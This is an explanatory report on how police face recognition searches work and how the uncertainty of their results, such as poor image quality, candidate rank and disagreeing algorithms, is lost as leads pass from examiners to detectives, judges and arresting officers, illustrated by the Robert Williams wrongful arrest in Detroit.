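# How the uncertainty of police face search results is lost as leads pass between analysts, detectives and agencies

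## How a police face search works and who handles the result

Police use face searches to try to identify an unknown person in a photo, mostly when they have footage of a crime but no suspect. The photo might be a still from a shop's security camera. Software compares it with a large collection of pictures of people whose names are on file and returns the faces it scores as most similar. The collection may hold thousands or millions of faces, and the person police are looking for may not be among them. This differs from the face check that unlocks a phone, which compares one face with one other and gives a yes or no answer.

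Many American police departments therefore classify the result as an investigative lead, meaning a suggestion about whom to investigate rather than an identification. The written policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, describes results as "strictly investigative leads", according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is helping Robert Dillon sue the city's police. They obtained a warrant for his arrest in 2024 over a crime he did not commit. In St. Louis, police policy describes results as "nonscientific" and bars officers from using them as the sole basis for a decision, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

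A result usually passes through several people before anyone makes an arrest. Each transfer from one person or agency to another is a handoff. Caveats can be lost at each handoff. A caveat is any statement or fact that limits what a reader may conclude from the result, such as a blurry image, the existence of other candidates or the words "lead only".

### From photo to report

The ACLU's filing describes the steps of a search in order. Although it was written to win the plaintiff's case, its account of how a search works is standard.

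Police begin with the probe image, a photo of the unknown person that often comes from a surveillance camera. The ACLU lists problems such an image can have: low resolution, bad lighting, shadows, a face turned away from the lens or partly covered, and even a facial expression. Any one of these makes the result less reliable, and several together make it worse. The search usually compares the probe image with mug shots and driver's license photos, in which the subject faces the camera in good light.

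The software finds the face in the probe image and may resize or enhance it, either automatically or with an operator's help. It then converts the facial features into a numerical code called a template. It compares this template with those of the photos in the gallery, a collection of photos of known people, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. The score measures how similar the two templates are, and some systems express it as a percentage while others use a scale up to 1,000. It is not the probability that the photos show the same person, so a score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that they do.

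A search of a large gallery can produce millions of scores, nearly all of them useless, so the software sorts them and returns only the highest-scoring faces. This is the candidate list, and each person on it is a candidate. The list can run to dozens or hundreds of faces, depending on the system's settings. One setting is the threshold, a score below which the system returns no candidate. Many police searches run without a threshold, so they return a list whether or not the right person is in the gallery. At most one candidate can be the person in the probe image. That person may be first on the list or far down it. If they are absent, every candidate is wrong.

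Next, someone compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether to pass any on. Sometimes a trained specialist does this. In Michigan, a state image examiner went through hundreds of returned photos and picked out Robert Williams, whom Detroit police then wrongly arrested. Elsewhere the investigator does it. A St. Louis transit detective whose work The Washington Post examined uploaded the image himself and built a case against one of the several people the program returned. Florida's training materials leave the decision to whoever uses the system, and the ACLU complains that they give no procedure for making it and no minimum image quality. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves.

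The last step is a report to whoever requested the search, which need not be a formal document. In a 2015 Jacksonville case, an analyst sent officers a man's photo and criminal history and told them he was the likely perpetrator, although the software had given the match a low confidence rating. In another case, the reply was an email with a name and a picture. By this stage, the list of candidates has often been narrowed to one person, and readers of the report can't see the others unless the sender attaches the list.

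### Where the search is run

A department may have its own face search system or share a regional or state one. The St. Louis system holds more than 250,000 mug shots from the area, so only people who have been arrested can turn up as candidates. Christopher Gatlin, whom police there wrongly arrested in 2021, was in the gallery because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates Florida's system, FACES, which as of 2022 contained over 38.5 million images and was open to at least 196 law enforcement agencies. FACES includes driver's license photos, so a Floridian who has never had any dealings with the police can turn up as a candidate.

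The second source is a fusion center, a state or regional office that collects information, shares it among police agencies and often runs face searches for them. The ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief* says that after a homicide in Cleveland in February 2024, city police sent a convenience store's footage to a state law enforcement intelligence group, which ran the search.

Police also use commercial services, the best known of which is Clearview AI. It sells police a face search over photos copied from the internet, mostly from social media. The Marshall Project's *What Happens When Your Social Media Photos End Up in the Hands of Police* put the collection at over 30 billion photos in 2023. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, which would be more than a sixth of all US law enforcement agencies. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure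 because Clearview does not publicly name most of its customers.

These sources overlap. The Ohio intelligence group used Clearview. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office runs searches for smaller departments nearby, including Jacksonville Beach. A search can also begin outside government. In one case, a bank's fraud investigator sent a suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition software. So a detective who knows which agency sent a name may not know which software or gallery produced it. A result's provenance includes the software and gallery used, who ran the search, and which image they searched.

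### The people in the chain

Most of what outsiders know about these handoffs comes from lawsuits and reporting on arrests that went wrong, so ordinary cases may be better documented than the ones below. Still, the roles follow much the same order everywhere, even where one person fills two or three of them.

The officer who requests the search has the footage and knows the circumstances of the crime. The person who runs the search sees the most of the result: the image as submitted, the gallery, the settings, the full candidate list and any scores the system displays. If a separate analyst reviews the result, they work from the probe image and the candidate list, and may know little about the case.

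The detective typically gets a name and a photo, and may also get a score, a criminal record or a warning that the result is only a lead. A second agency can receive less. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, write that the bank investigator with the email list told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had produced Kimberlee Williams's name, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her.

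Prosecutors and judges then learn about the result through documents that police write for other purposes. A prosecutor works from the police report and the evidence police provide. A judge deciding on a warrant reads an affidavit, the officer's sworn statement of the grounds for it, and normally sees nothing else about the search. The officer chooses what to include. In the Cleveland case, the detective was warned that the result was only a lead, then left the technology out of the affidavit altogether, according to the brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers [NACDL], 2026).

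The officers who make the arrest may be far from the investigation and may have only the warrant, which gives a name and an offense. US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for police in Fargo, North Dakota, and Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana. The documents used to arrest Reid did not mention face recognition.

The defense is the last to learn of the search and depends on what the prosecution discloses. Gatlin's public defender found out about the search because the police report happened to mention it. The charging complaint said only that he "has been identified". The Washington Post found that, as of January 2025, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they had used facial recognition.

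### What a reader would need to know

Anyone further down this chain would need a fairly short list of facts to judge a result, and most of those facts exist at the time of the search.

| Fact | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Image used | Whether the face was clear enough to search, and whether anyone had edited the picture |
| Gallery | Who could appear as a candidate, and how likely it was that the person sought was in there |
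| Software | How to read the score, since each algorithm has its own way of measuring likeness |
| Threshold | Whether the system could have returned nobody |
| Number of candidates | How many other people the same search put forward |
| Rank | Whether this candidate stood first or fortieth |
| Scores | How far this candidate stood from the others on the list |
| Reviewer | Who chose this candidate, with what training, and knowing what about the case |
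| Searches that found nothing | Whether other images or other galleries failed to produce the same person |

The result in the last row is the easiest to lose. A search without a threshold always returns faces, so "nothing" often means that a reviewer found nobody on the list worth passing on. Unless someone writes that down, a detective who receives a name from the third search cannot know about the first two.

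A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires agencies to keep records of all face recognition examinations, in line with rules that include those on exculpatory evidence (evidence that helps the accused). A requirement to keep records does not by itself require agencies to pass them on with the search result. The ACLU reads the Jacksonville Beach policy as having no rule on what officers must tell a judge about the limits of a search.

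### How many wrongful arrests are known

The ACLU's July 2026 filing lists 15 publicly known cases in which US police wrongly arrested someone after relying on an incorrect face search result. Garvie (2023), writing for defense lawyers, knew of five. Yu and Wessler counted 14 when Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public in April 2026. In June, news reports added the case of Jalil Richardson, a Charlotte man who spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested him. Most of the people on the list are Black.

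The ACLU's count of 15 is probably already too low. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective in Florence. Osorio is not on the ACLU's list. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have followed if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he arrived at Osorio's name, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing. A 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, called "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), may be another case, but it is unclear whether he is already among the 15.

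The total also depends on which cases are counted. The Washington Post counted eight in January 2025, including Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's list. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but the bank had given police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate check.

Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests face searches have led to. Most departments have no duty to report that they use the searches, and few keep records of them. The Post identified 75 departments that use them, obtained records from 40, and found enough detail to assess only 23. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people whom the software had returned as possible matches, without any independent evidence tying them to the crime. Some of those arrested may well have been guilty, but the finding suggests that the conditions for a wrongful arrest are common.

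Cases also become public late. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, but the public did not hear of it until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. Other cases may never do so, because when an innocent person pleads guilty, there is no dropped charge to attract attention. Garvie notes that Nijeer Parks, who was wrongly arrested in New Jersey in 2019, considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence.

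The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no public tally of how many searches led to an arrest. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that US police had run more than a million searches on its platform, but that figure covers only one company.

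## What a similarity score and a ranked list say about identity

Even a complete tally of searches and arrests would give only an average. A detective with one result needs to know how likely it is that this candidate is the person in the probe image. Nobody can work that out from the similarity score alone, even when it is given as a percentage, like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case.

### Why a score is not a probability

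The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs regular public tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the results, says that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match, or non-match". Each developer chooses its own scale, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score often changes between versions of the same product.

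In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) compared two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using four algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from the developer Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, and a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.562. The lower score was much stronger evidence that the photos showed the same person, because fewer than one in two million pairs of photos of different people score that high with Paravision's algorithm, while one in 500 reach 0.562 with NEC's. A 2024 algorithm from IDEMIA scored the Lennon pair at 6803.72, which was as strong a result as Paravision's. A 2014 product from Cogent scored it at 2521, which was close to worthless as evidence, since 48% of pairs of different people would score at least that high.

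A similarity score means something only alongside the software's record on pairs of photos whose subjects are known, and even then it describes only the two photos compared. In the basic design, the software gives a pair the same score whether the gallery holds a hundred people or a hundred million, and whether or not it includes a photo of the right person. The gallery's size and the presence of that photo both affect the chance that a candidate is the right person, sometimes greatly.

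### How a large gallery produces lookalikes

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. Multiplying it by the number of photos in the gallery gives the average number of wrong photos a search will return. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of the 38.5 million images in Florida's FACES system would return about 38 wrong ones. They might show fewer than 38 people, since a gallery can hold several photos of one person. If the person police are looking for is not in the gallery, every image the search returns will be wrong.

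One in a million sounds strict, and it is roughly the rate Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID. A search runs that small risk again with every photo in the gallery. Grother gives a formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns anybody at all, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photos:

q = 1 − (1 − f)^N

This chance, q, is the false positive identification rate. The term (1 − f)^N is the probability that all N comparisons stay below the threshold. When N × f is much smaller than 1, q is roughly equal to N × f. Grother's example is a casino with photos of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, and 10,000 such visitors a day would set off about five. With 38.5 million photos, the same false match rate makes a false positive practically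 certain. To reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000, the operator would need a threshold that only one in 38.5 billion comparisons between different people would pass.

The formula is a simplification. Grother notes that some algorithms keep the false positive identification rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. The false match rate also varies from person to person, so a single published rate can be far too low for the person in a particular photo. In 2019 NIST reported higher rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. In a more recent NIST test, one algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, partly because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times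 that of Eastern European women.

A larger gallery also tends to make the best wrong candidate more convincing. In the basic design, adding photos can raise the highest wrong score but never lower it. A person comparing the two faces will probably find the mistake harder to spot when the lookalike is closer.

### The chance that the first candidate is right

Four quantities determine how likely it is that the first candidate on a list is the right person:

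- p is the chance, before the search, that the person in the probe image is in the gallery.
- h, the hit rate, is how often a search for someone in the gallery puts that person first and above any threshold.
- e is how often a search for someone in the gallery puts somebody else first and above any threshold.
- q is the false positive identification rate, as above.

Not all researchers count errors this way. NIST's false positive identification rate covers only searches for people who are not in the gallery, while *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) also counts searches that return someone else when the right person is in the gallery. Using a separate letter for this second kind of error distinguishes it from the first.

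The first candidate is right only if the person is in the gallery and the search puts them first, which has a probability of p × h. There are two routes to a wrong first candidate. Either the person is in the gallery and the search prefers someone else (p × e), or the person is not in the gallery and the search returns someone anyway ((1 − p) × q). Dividing the right results by all the results that produce a name gives:

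chance that the first candidate is right = ph / (ph + pe + (1 − p)q)

The table applies this to 1,000 searches at a time, using made-up rates. Without a threshold, h is 0.9, e is 0.1 and q is 1, because every search returns someone. A strict threshold hides a few right candidates and many wrong ones, lowering h to 0.85, e to 0.01 and q to 0.05.

| Type of search | p | First candidate right | First candidate wrong | Nobody returned | Chance that the first candidate is right |
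|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.5 | 450 | 550 | 0 | 45% |
| No threshold | 0.2 | 180 | 820 | 0 | 18% |
| Strict threshold | 0.5 | 425 | 30 | 545 | 93% |
| Strict threshold | 0.2 | 170 | 42 | 788 | 80% |

A police report could call the first candidate a "match" in every row. The software performs the same in the top two rows, and the chance falls from 45% to 18% only because the person is less likely to be in the gallery in the second.

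Without a threshold, h and e add up to 1 and q equals 1, so the formula simplifies to p × h. The probability that the first candidate is the right person therefore cannot exceed p, the probability that the person is in the gallery, and would equal p only if the software were perfect.

All these figures are averages, for use when a reader knows only that a candidate ranked first. Someone who also knew the candidate's score, and how that software's scores behave on similar images, could better estimate the chance that the candidate is the right person. An exceptionally high score can raise that chance far above the average. But such estimates are hard to make well. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) reports that the score alone is an unreliable guide to whether the top-ranked photo shows the right person.

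Nobody knows p, the probability that the culprit is in the gallery, exactly, but the facts of a case can suggest a rough value. The St. Louis mug shot gallery won't include a culprit who has no local arrest record. FACES has driver's license photos, so it probably includes most Florida drivers but may not include a tourist. Adding photos to a gallery raises p but also adds lookalikes, so a larger gallery isn't always worse to search.

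An operator can also change the threshold partway through a search. Grother describes a search with Clearview AI, using invented scores, in which a threshold of 45 returns nobody. The operator can then lower it to 42, which returns two leads. The search at 42 has a higher q than the search at 45, and a report that gave only the two names would not show that the first search returned nobody.

### What NIST's tests measure

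NIST publishes results with and without a score threshold. It considers those without a threshold appropriate for police investigations, where a person reviews the candidates, and those with one appropriate for automated uses such as boarding aircraft. Its testers measure misses by searching for people they know are in the gallery, and separately measure false positives by searching for people they know are absent. A hit rate without a threshold therefore describes only searches in which the person is certain to be in the gallery (p = 1), which investigators can't assume.

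The hit rates are very high. In March 2025, software from the company Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of such searches, using webcam photos as probe images and a gallery of 1.6 million mug shots, with no threshold. That result ranked only 11th, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. NEC ranked first in the test with a gallery of 12 million mug shots. Its error rate was 0.07%, but the article does not give the threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported an earlier NEC result that missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned somebody. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mug shot categories, including the gallery of 12 million.

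Most surveillance stills are much worse than the images behind these numbers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, relied mainly on 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled live photos" of 12.3 million people. The visa-style photos in NIST's demographic tests were taken with a dedicated camera and an attendant present. Of the probe images in the results above, the webcam photos are probably the closest to police footage, and Keyless's technology chief, Paolo Gasti, argues that the webcam tests "better reflect the real world". NIST describes those photos as medium quality, with faults of pose, cropping and exposure, but a shop camera may catch a moving person from above, at a distance that leaves only a few pixels between the eyes. NIST separately tests face recognition on video of people who aren't cooperating with the camera, but the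 percentages that vendors advertise here don't come from those tests.

Grother lists what a search needs to succeed every time. It must use a recent, leading algorithm. The right person must be in the gallery, in a photo that is not too old. The probe image must be free of manipulation and have few quality problems. Even then there are exceptions, such as twins. Police can choose their software and judge the image, but they usually can't know whether the person is in the gallery.

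The age of the gallery photo can greatly affect whether a search finds the person. In a NIST test with 1.6 million people in the gallery, Clearview's February 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the gallery photo was from their early teens and the probe image was taken ten years later. Other developers' algorithms did much better, and people between 30 and 60 were the easiest to find.

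### What better software changes

The evidence supports vendors' argument that face recognition has improved enormously. In March 2021 IDEMIA led NIST's test with 99.65% correct on 1.6 million images (Biometric Update, *Idemia's facial recognition ranks first on NIST's new 1:N leaderboard*). Two years later it reached 99.88% on 12 million mug shots (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). The conditions may not have been identical, but the error rate fell by about two-thirds while the gallery grew more than sevenfold. IDEMIA Public Security says that its errors in searches with visa and border photos have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

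Algorithms have also become better at matching difficult photos. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photos of himself. Algorithms from around 2023 ranked the portrait first, with high scores, even when he was wearing sunglasses or had turned his head 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could do the same with a photo taken in full profile. A few photos remained too hard. With one, the portrait did not appear among the first 50 candidates, and with another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15.

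The vendors' case is hard to dispute for good images and a strict threshold. If e is negligible, the 2024 NEC result means that a first candidate above the threshold is right 99.6% of the time, even when there is only a 20% chance that the person is in the gallery. Better software helps far less in a search without a threshold. At the same 20%, raising the hit rate from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the chance that the first candidate is right from 18% to 20%. Grother puts the false alarm rate of such a search at 100% when the person is not in the gallery, however good the algorithm is.

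These gains do not reach every police search. Grother warns that an agency may still be running an old algorithm. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that systems that are almost perfect on good photos can have false positive identification rates above 20% on poor ones. Suppose q rises from 0.05 to 0.2 in the strict-threshold example and nothing else changes. The chance that the first candidate is right drops from 93% to 80% if p is 0.5, and from 80% to 51% if p is 0.2. In practice, a poor image would probably lower the hit rate as well.

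### From scores to likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists' standard measure of a score's strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the score occurs when two photos show the same person than when they show different people. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Multiplying the prior odds that the photos show the same person by the ratio gives the odds after the comparison. Some examiners translate ranges of ratios into words such as "weak", "medium" or "strong" (*3D Face Reconstruction*, 2023).

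*Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), a critique of likelihood ratios based on similarity scores, describes how they are usually calculated. An analyst collects scores from many pairs of photos that show the same person and many pairs that show different people. Each set of scores forms a curve showing how common each score is. The likelihood ratio is the height of the same-person curve at the observed score divided by the height of the different-person curve at that score.

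Even a correct likelihood ratio is easy to misuse after a search. Suppose that 20% of same-person pairs score close to the observed value, but only two in a million different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000. In a gallery of a million people, though, about two strangers would score in that range by chance. If p, the probability that the right person is in the gallery, is 0.5, the chance that they are in it and also score in that range is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. That makes an average of 0.1 right candidates to two wrong ones, so a candidate with that score has roughly a 5% chance of being the right person. An analyst who multiplied the 50:50 odds that the right person was in the gallery by 100,000 would wrongly arrive at 99.999%, because those odds apply to the gallery as a whole and not to any one candidate.

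An agency can avoid the error by calibrating whole searches. It searches its own gallery with photos of known people, some in the gallery and some not, then compares how often a given score occurs among correct first candidates and among wrong ones. The resulting ratio accounts for the gallery's size, because the wrong first candidates are already the closest lookalikes in that gallery. The ratio holds only for that gallery or one very like it.

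Calibration means adjusting likelihood ratios to match the outcomes of cases where the truth is known. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), a well-calibrated ratio works across a wide range of decision thresholds, so users can set their own threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is. A detective deciding whether to check an alibi could accept a lower ratio than a judge deciding whether to allow an arrest. Voice recognition researchers adopted the idea early, and NIST required entrants in its 2012 speaker recognition evaluation to submit their scores as likelihood ratios.

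The main obstacle for police is getting suitable pairs of photos. The pairs must go through the same version of the software and resemble the case in image quality, angle and the subjects' demographics. Pairs of different people are easy to produce, because a thousand stills and a thousand mug shots make about a million pairs. Same-person pairs are scarce, because each requires a surveillance still of someone police have identified by other means. Synthetic faces may help with testing. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* uses them to measure errors over 256 simulated runs, in which the software compares a face with 167 others. Researchers can also use simulation to check the method itself, by calculating the true ratio and comparing it with the one built from scores, as in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016).

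### What works on poor images

Pangelinan and colleagues tested how well software can determine whether the person in a poor image is in the gallery. They degraded mug shots of Black men by blurring them or by lowering their resolution until only five or six pixels separated the eyes. Their galleries held between 2,500 and about 13,000 people.

As image quality fell, a threshold set on clear images rejected more than 98% of the people who were in the gallery, while still correctly rejecting nearly everyone who was not. This seems to conflict with Grother's finding that low resolution can give photos of two different people a high score. Different algorithms and different kinds of image damage may explain the conflict. A police agency therefore can't assume that a threshold will screen out false matches when the image is bad. Resetting the threshold for every mix of image quality, gallery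 and demographics would help, but Pangelinan and colleagues consider that infeasible because operators can't know in advance which mix the next probe image will involve.

Their alternative runs the search with ten separately trained versions of an algorithm, ignores the scores, and accepts the first candidate only if all ten versions rank the same person first. The versions should keep ranking the right person first, but when they are wrong, they tend to pick different lookalikes. On the worst images, all ten agreed in only 28% to 46% of searches for people who were in the gallery, but when they did agree, they had the right person at least 97% of the time. They agreed on a wrong person in about 2% to 3% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. Based on those results, with a gallery of 12,500 people, an agreed candidate would have about a 93% chance of being right if p is 0.5,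 and 81% if p is 0.2.

Agreement between versions does not prove a match, because even on clear images all ten agreed on the same wrong person in 6% to 8% of searches for people who were absent from the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* examines another clue, the ranks of the first candidate's other photos. If the candidate is the right person, those photos should also appear near the top. A lookalike who came first because of a beard, an expression or the lighting in one picture tends to have other photos further down. This works only when the gallery holds more than one photo of the candidate.

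Both methods need testing on real police footage. The degraded mug shots still showed people facing the camera in even light, and the ten versions shared the same design and training photos, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The galleries were also far smaller than FACES, which holds tens of millions of photos. As the number of people in the gallery rose from 2,500 to 12,500, the share of enrolled people whom all ten versions found in the worst images fell from 46% to 33%.

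## How an analyst turns a candidate list into one name

Software often can't determine whether the person in a poor image is in the gallery, so whoever reviews the candidate list has to decide. The best-documented example is the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams. His lawsuit made public the request form, the examiner's notes and sworn testimony from people at nearly every stage.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours over a theft he had not committed. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, which represented him, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition result. The city settled in June 2024.

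### What Detroit sent

On October 2, 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes. According to the complaint the ACLU filed for Williams, the thief had his back to the cameras for most of that time, and they recorded his face only from above and at a distance, shaded by the brim of his cap. A salesperson spoke with him face to face for about 25 seconds, but detectives never got an identification from anyone who had been in the store.

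The case sat untouched for five months. On March 8, 2019, Detective Levan Adams asked Rathe Yager, an analyst in the department's crime intelligence unit, for a face search, and Yager passed the request to the Michigan State Police. The state's gallery, unlike Detroit's, included driver's license photos. Krystal Howard, who manages the state's face search unit, said this was probably why Detroit kept sending requests (*Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard*, 2023). State examiners processed 377 requests for Detroit between May 2014 and July 2019, according to an email that a lawyer read aloud in the *Deposition Duces Tecum of John Fennessey* (2023).

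The request form, Michigan State Police's *Digital Image Analysis Request* (2019), is one page long. It lists Yager's name and phone number but not the detective's. It lists the crime as "Retail Fraud- Theft" and dates it October 5, the day the store reported the theft, three days after it happened. The form has no space for where the images came from, how tall the man was or whether anyone had seen him up close.

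Withholding information about a suspect from the examiner keeps it from biasing the comparison. Howard said that her examiners learn nothing about the crime except its type. But this leaves the examiner with only the face to go on, and in this case the images showed little of it.

### Two lists of 243 photos

Jennifer Coulson, a digital image examiner, picked up the request from a shared inbox. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she said she chose one of the three images Detroit had attached. She cropped other people out of it, leaving part of a stranger's shoulder in one corner, and made no other changes. Michigan had no fixed standard for an acceptable probe image. Howard said examiners ask themselves whether they can see the features well enough to testify about them.

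The software then ran three searches. Algorithms from two companies, Rank One and NEC, each searched the state's gallery of roughly 50 million photos, which included mug shots and photos from current and expired driver's licenses. A third algorithm searched the FBI's photos. The state's two algorithms return either 243 photos or none, and the FBI's returns 50 or none. Michigan had not asked its vendor to set a threshold.

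Rank One returned 243 photos, with Williams ranked ninth. NEC searched the same gallery and also returned 243 photos, but Williams was not among them. The FBI search returned nothing.

None of this proves that Williams was the wrong man. Howard described the NEC algorithm as "antiquated" and believed the state had not paid for an update since 2001, so the algorithm's failure to list Williams is weak evidence in his favor. The FBI's result is weaker still, because the FBI does not hold Michigan's license photos. It might mean that the thief had no mug shot there, or that the algorithm couldn't find a usable face in the image. Nobody asked which it was, and neither Howard nor Coulson knew.

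Even so, the results gave reason for doubt. Eight photos had scored higher than his on one list, and NEC's algorithm returned 243 photos, but not his. The consensus method that Pangelinan and colleagues tested, which accepts a candidate only if every version of an algorithm ranks that person first, would have rejected him. When counsel asked Coulson what she had done with the information that NEC had not returned Williams, she answered, "Nothing." State procedure did not require her to act on it.

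A lookalike's other photos tend to rank lower, so an examiner has reason to check them. According to the ACLU, the photo of Williams in ninth place came from an expired license, and the state also held a newer photo that did not come up. Howard believed that only one picture of Williams had appeared. Michigan's software lets examiners open every photo of a candidate with a click, but they don't have to. Coulson did not recall whether she had looked for other photos of Williams, and she testified that she had not checked whether the license was current.

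### How the examiner chose

Coulson compares faces feature by feature, which examiners call morphological comparison. She starts at the top of the list and looks at details such as the corners of the eyes, the way the nostrils join the face, the outline of the lips and the pattern of facial hair. If the probe image is very clear, she usually stops after about 25 photos, because the right person tends to be among them. If the image is poor, she may look at 150. She could not remember how many she had compared in this case, or whether she had kept going after reaching Williams.

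She did remember what had persuaded her. She "liked" the placement of his features, the tip of his nose and the distance between the inner corners of his eyes. She "loved" the shape of his nostrils, his facial hair, the thickness of his lips and the lines in his cheeks. These are reasons to think two faces look alike, but they aren't evidence of how many other men in Michigan have similar noses and lips.

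The state's photo gallery is about 200,000 times the size of the 243-photo list, so an examiner should expect close lookalikes near the top of the list even when the thief is not in the gallery.

Each photo on the list had a score out of 1,000 printed beneath it. Howard said the unit trains examiners to judge the faces and ignore the scores, and Coulson said she did not look at the scores. The photos still appeared in order of score, so both knew the software's strongest candidates came first. Ignoring the scores may protect an examiner's judgment, but the state could still have added them to the report after the examiner had chosen a candidate.

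Michigan's examiners return one name or none. Howard explained that they are trained to choose from the list and shouldn't leave that choice to people in the field. This is a sensible precaution against a detective choosing whichever candidate best fits a theory. But the detective gets the same kind of report whether one candidate stood out or several looked equally plausible. An examiner may also stop after finding a face that seems right, so "one viable candidate" doesn't mean the examiner ruled out the rest.

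### The notes that stayed in Michigan

For each lead, the examiner fills in a supplement to the report. The one for Williams, Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information*, has the number BID-39641-19. Under the quality of the probe image, the form offers two boxes, "Good" and "Poor", and the examiner ticked "Poor". Another tick records that the man's head was turned to one side. The supplement then goes through 13 features of the head and face:

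| What the examiner recorded | Features |
|---|---|
| Obstructed by the hat | Head shape, hairline, forehead and brow ridge, eyebrows |
| Obstructed by hair | Chin and jawline |
| Not visible, or not fully visible | Neck, ears |
| Partly obstructed by the hat, but composition "appears to be consistent" | Face shape |
| "Consistent" | Eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks, facial hair |

The examiner could not properly compare seven of the 13 features and saw only part of an eighth. She described the remaining five as consistent and recorded no differences. In her testimony, she listed the position of the tips of his ears among the things she had liked, although the supplement marks the ears as not fully visible. She may have meant the part she could see.

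"Consistent" means only that the examiner saw nothing in that feature to rule Williams out. A reader who gets only her conclusion won't know that she couldn't compare seven other features, and so won't understand how little she had to go on.

The supplement covers only the candidate the examiner chose. Coulson testified that she prepares no such record for the people she compares and rejects. Nobody can later see how closely the others resembled the person in the search image, or check whether the same five features were also consistent for the man who ranked fourth.

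### The second opinion

Before a lead leaves the unit, someone else has to approve it. Howard said that a lead based on a license photo needs two colleagues or one supervisor to agree, and that a single objection stops it. Coulson emailed hers to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, who agreed with it.

The email contained the lead report and, as far as Coulson recalled, no message. She did not attach the supplement or the candidate lists, because that was not the unit's practice. Reviewers can open the original search. Howard put the share who do at "50/50", but she wasn't sure, and she didn't know whether Yankowski had opened it.

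If Yankowski did not open it, she could judge whether the man in the probe image looked like Williams, but not the more important question of whether he looked more like someone else on the lists. In that case, she may also not have known that two algorithms disagreed about Williams. She did know that a trained colleague had already picked Williams.

At the depositions, the city's lawyer emphasized how many checks the lead had passed. Coulson had considered the image suitable, two of the three searches had returned lists, and a second examiner had agreed. The lists add little to that argument because, without a threshold, the state's algorithms return 243 photos whenever they detect a face, whether or not any of them show the right person.

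The unit also could not learn much from its mistakes. Howard said examiners try to ask police a month or two later whether a lead was successful, but often hear nothing back. She thought these follow-ups might have started only after 2019, and she did not know what share of leads had turned out to be right.

### What reached Detroit

On March 11, 2019, Detroit police received only the lead report, which showed the probe image and Williams's license photo. According to the ACLU, the report did not include the score or any of the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them. The state police kept the supplement, which contained the examiner's rating of the image as poor. Nobody in Detroit contacted Coulson about the lead before or after it arrived.

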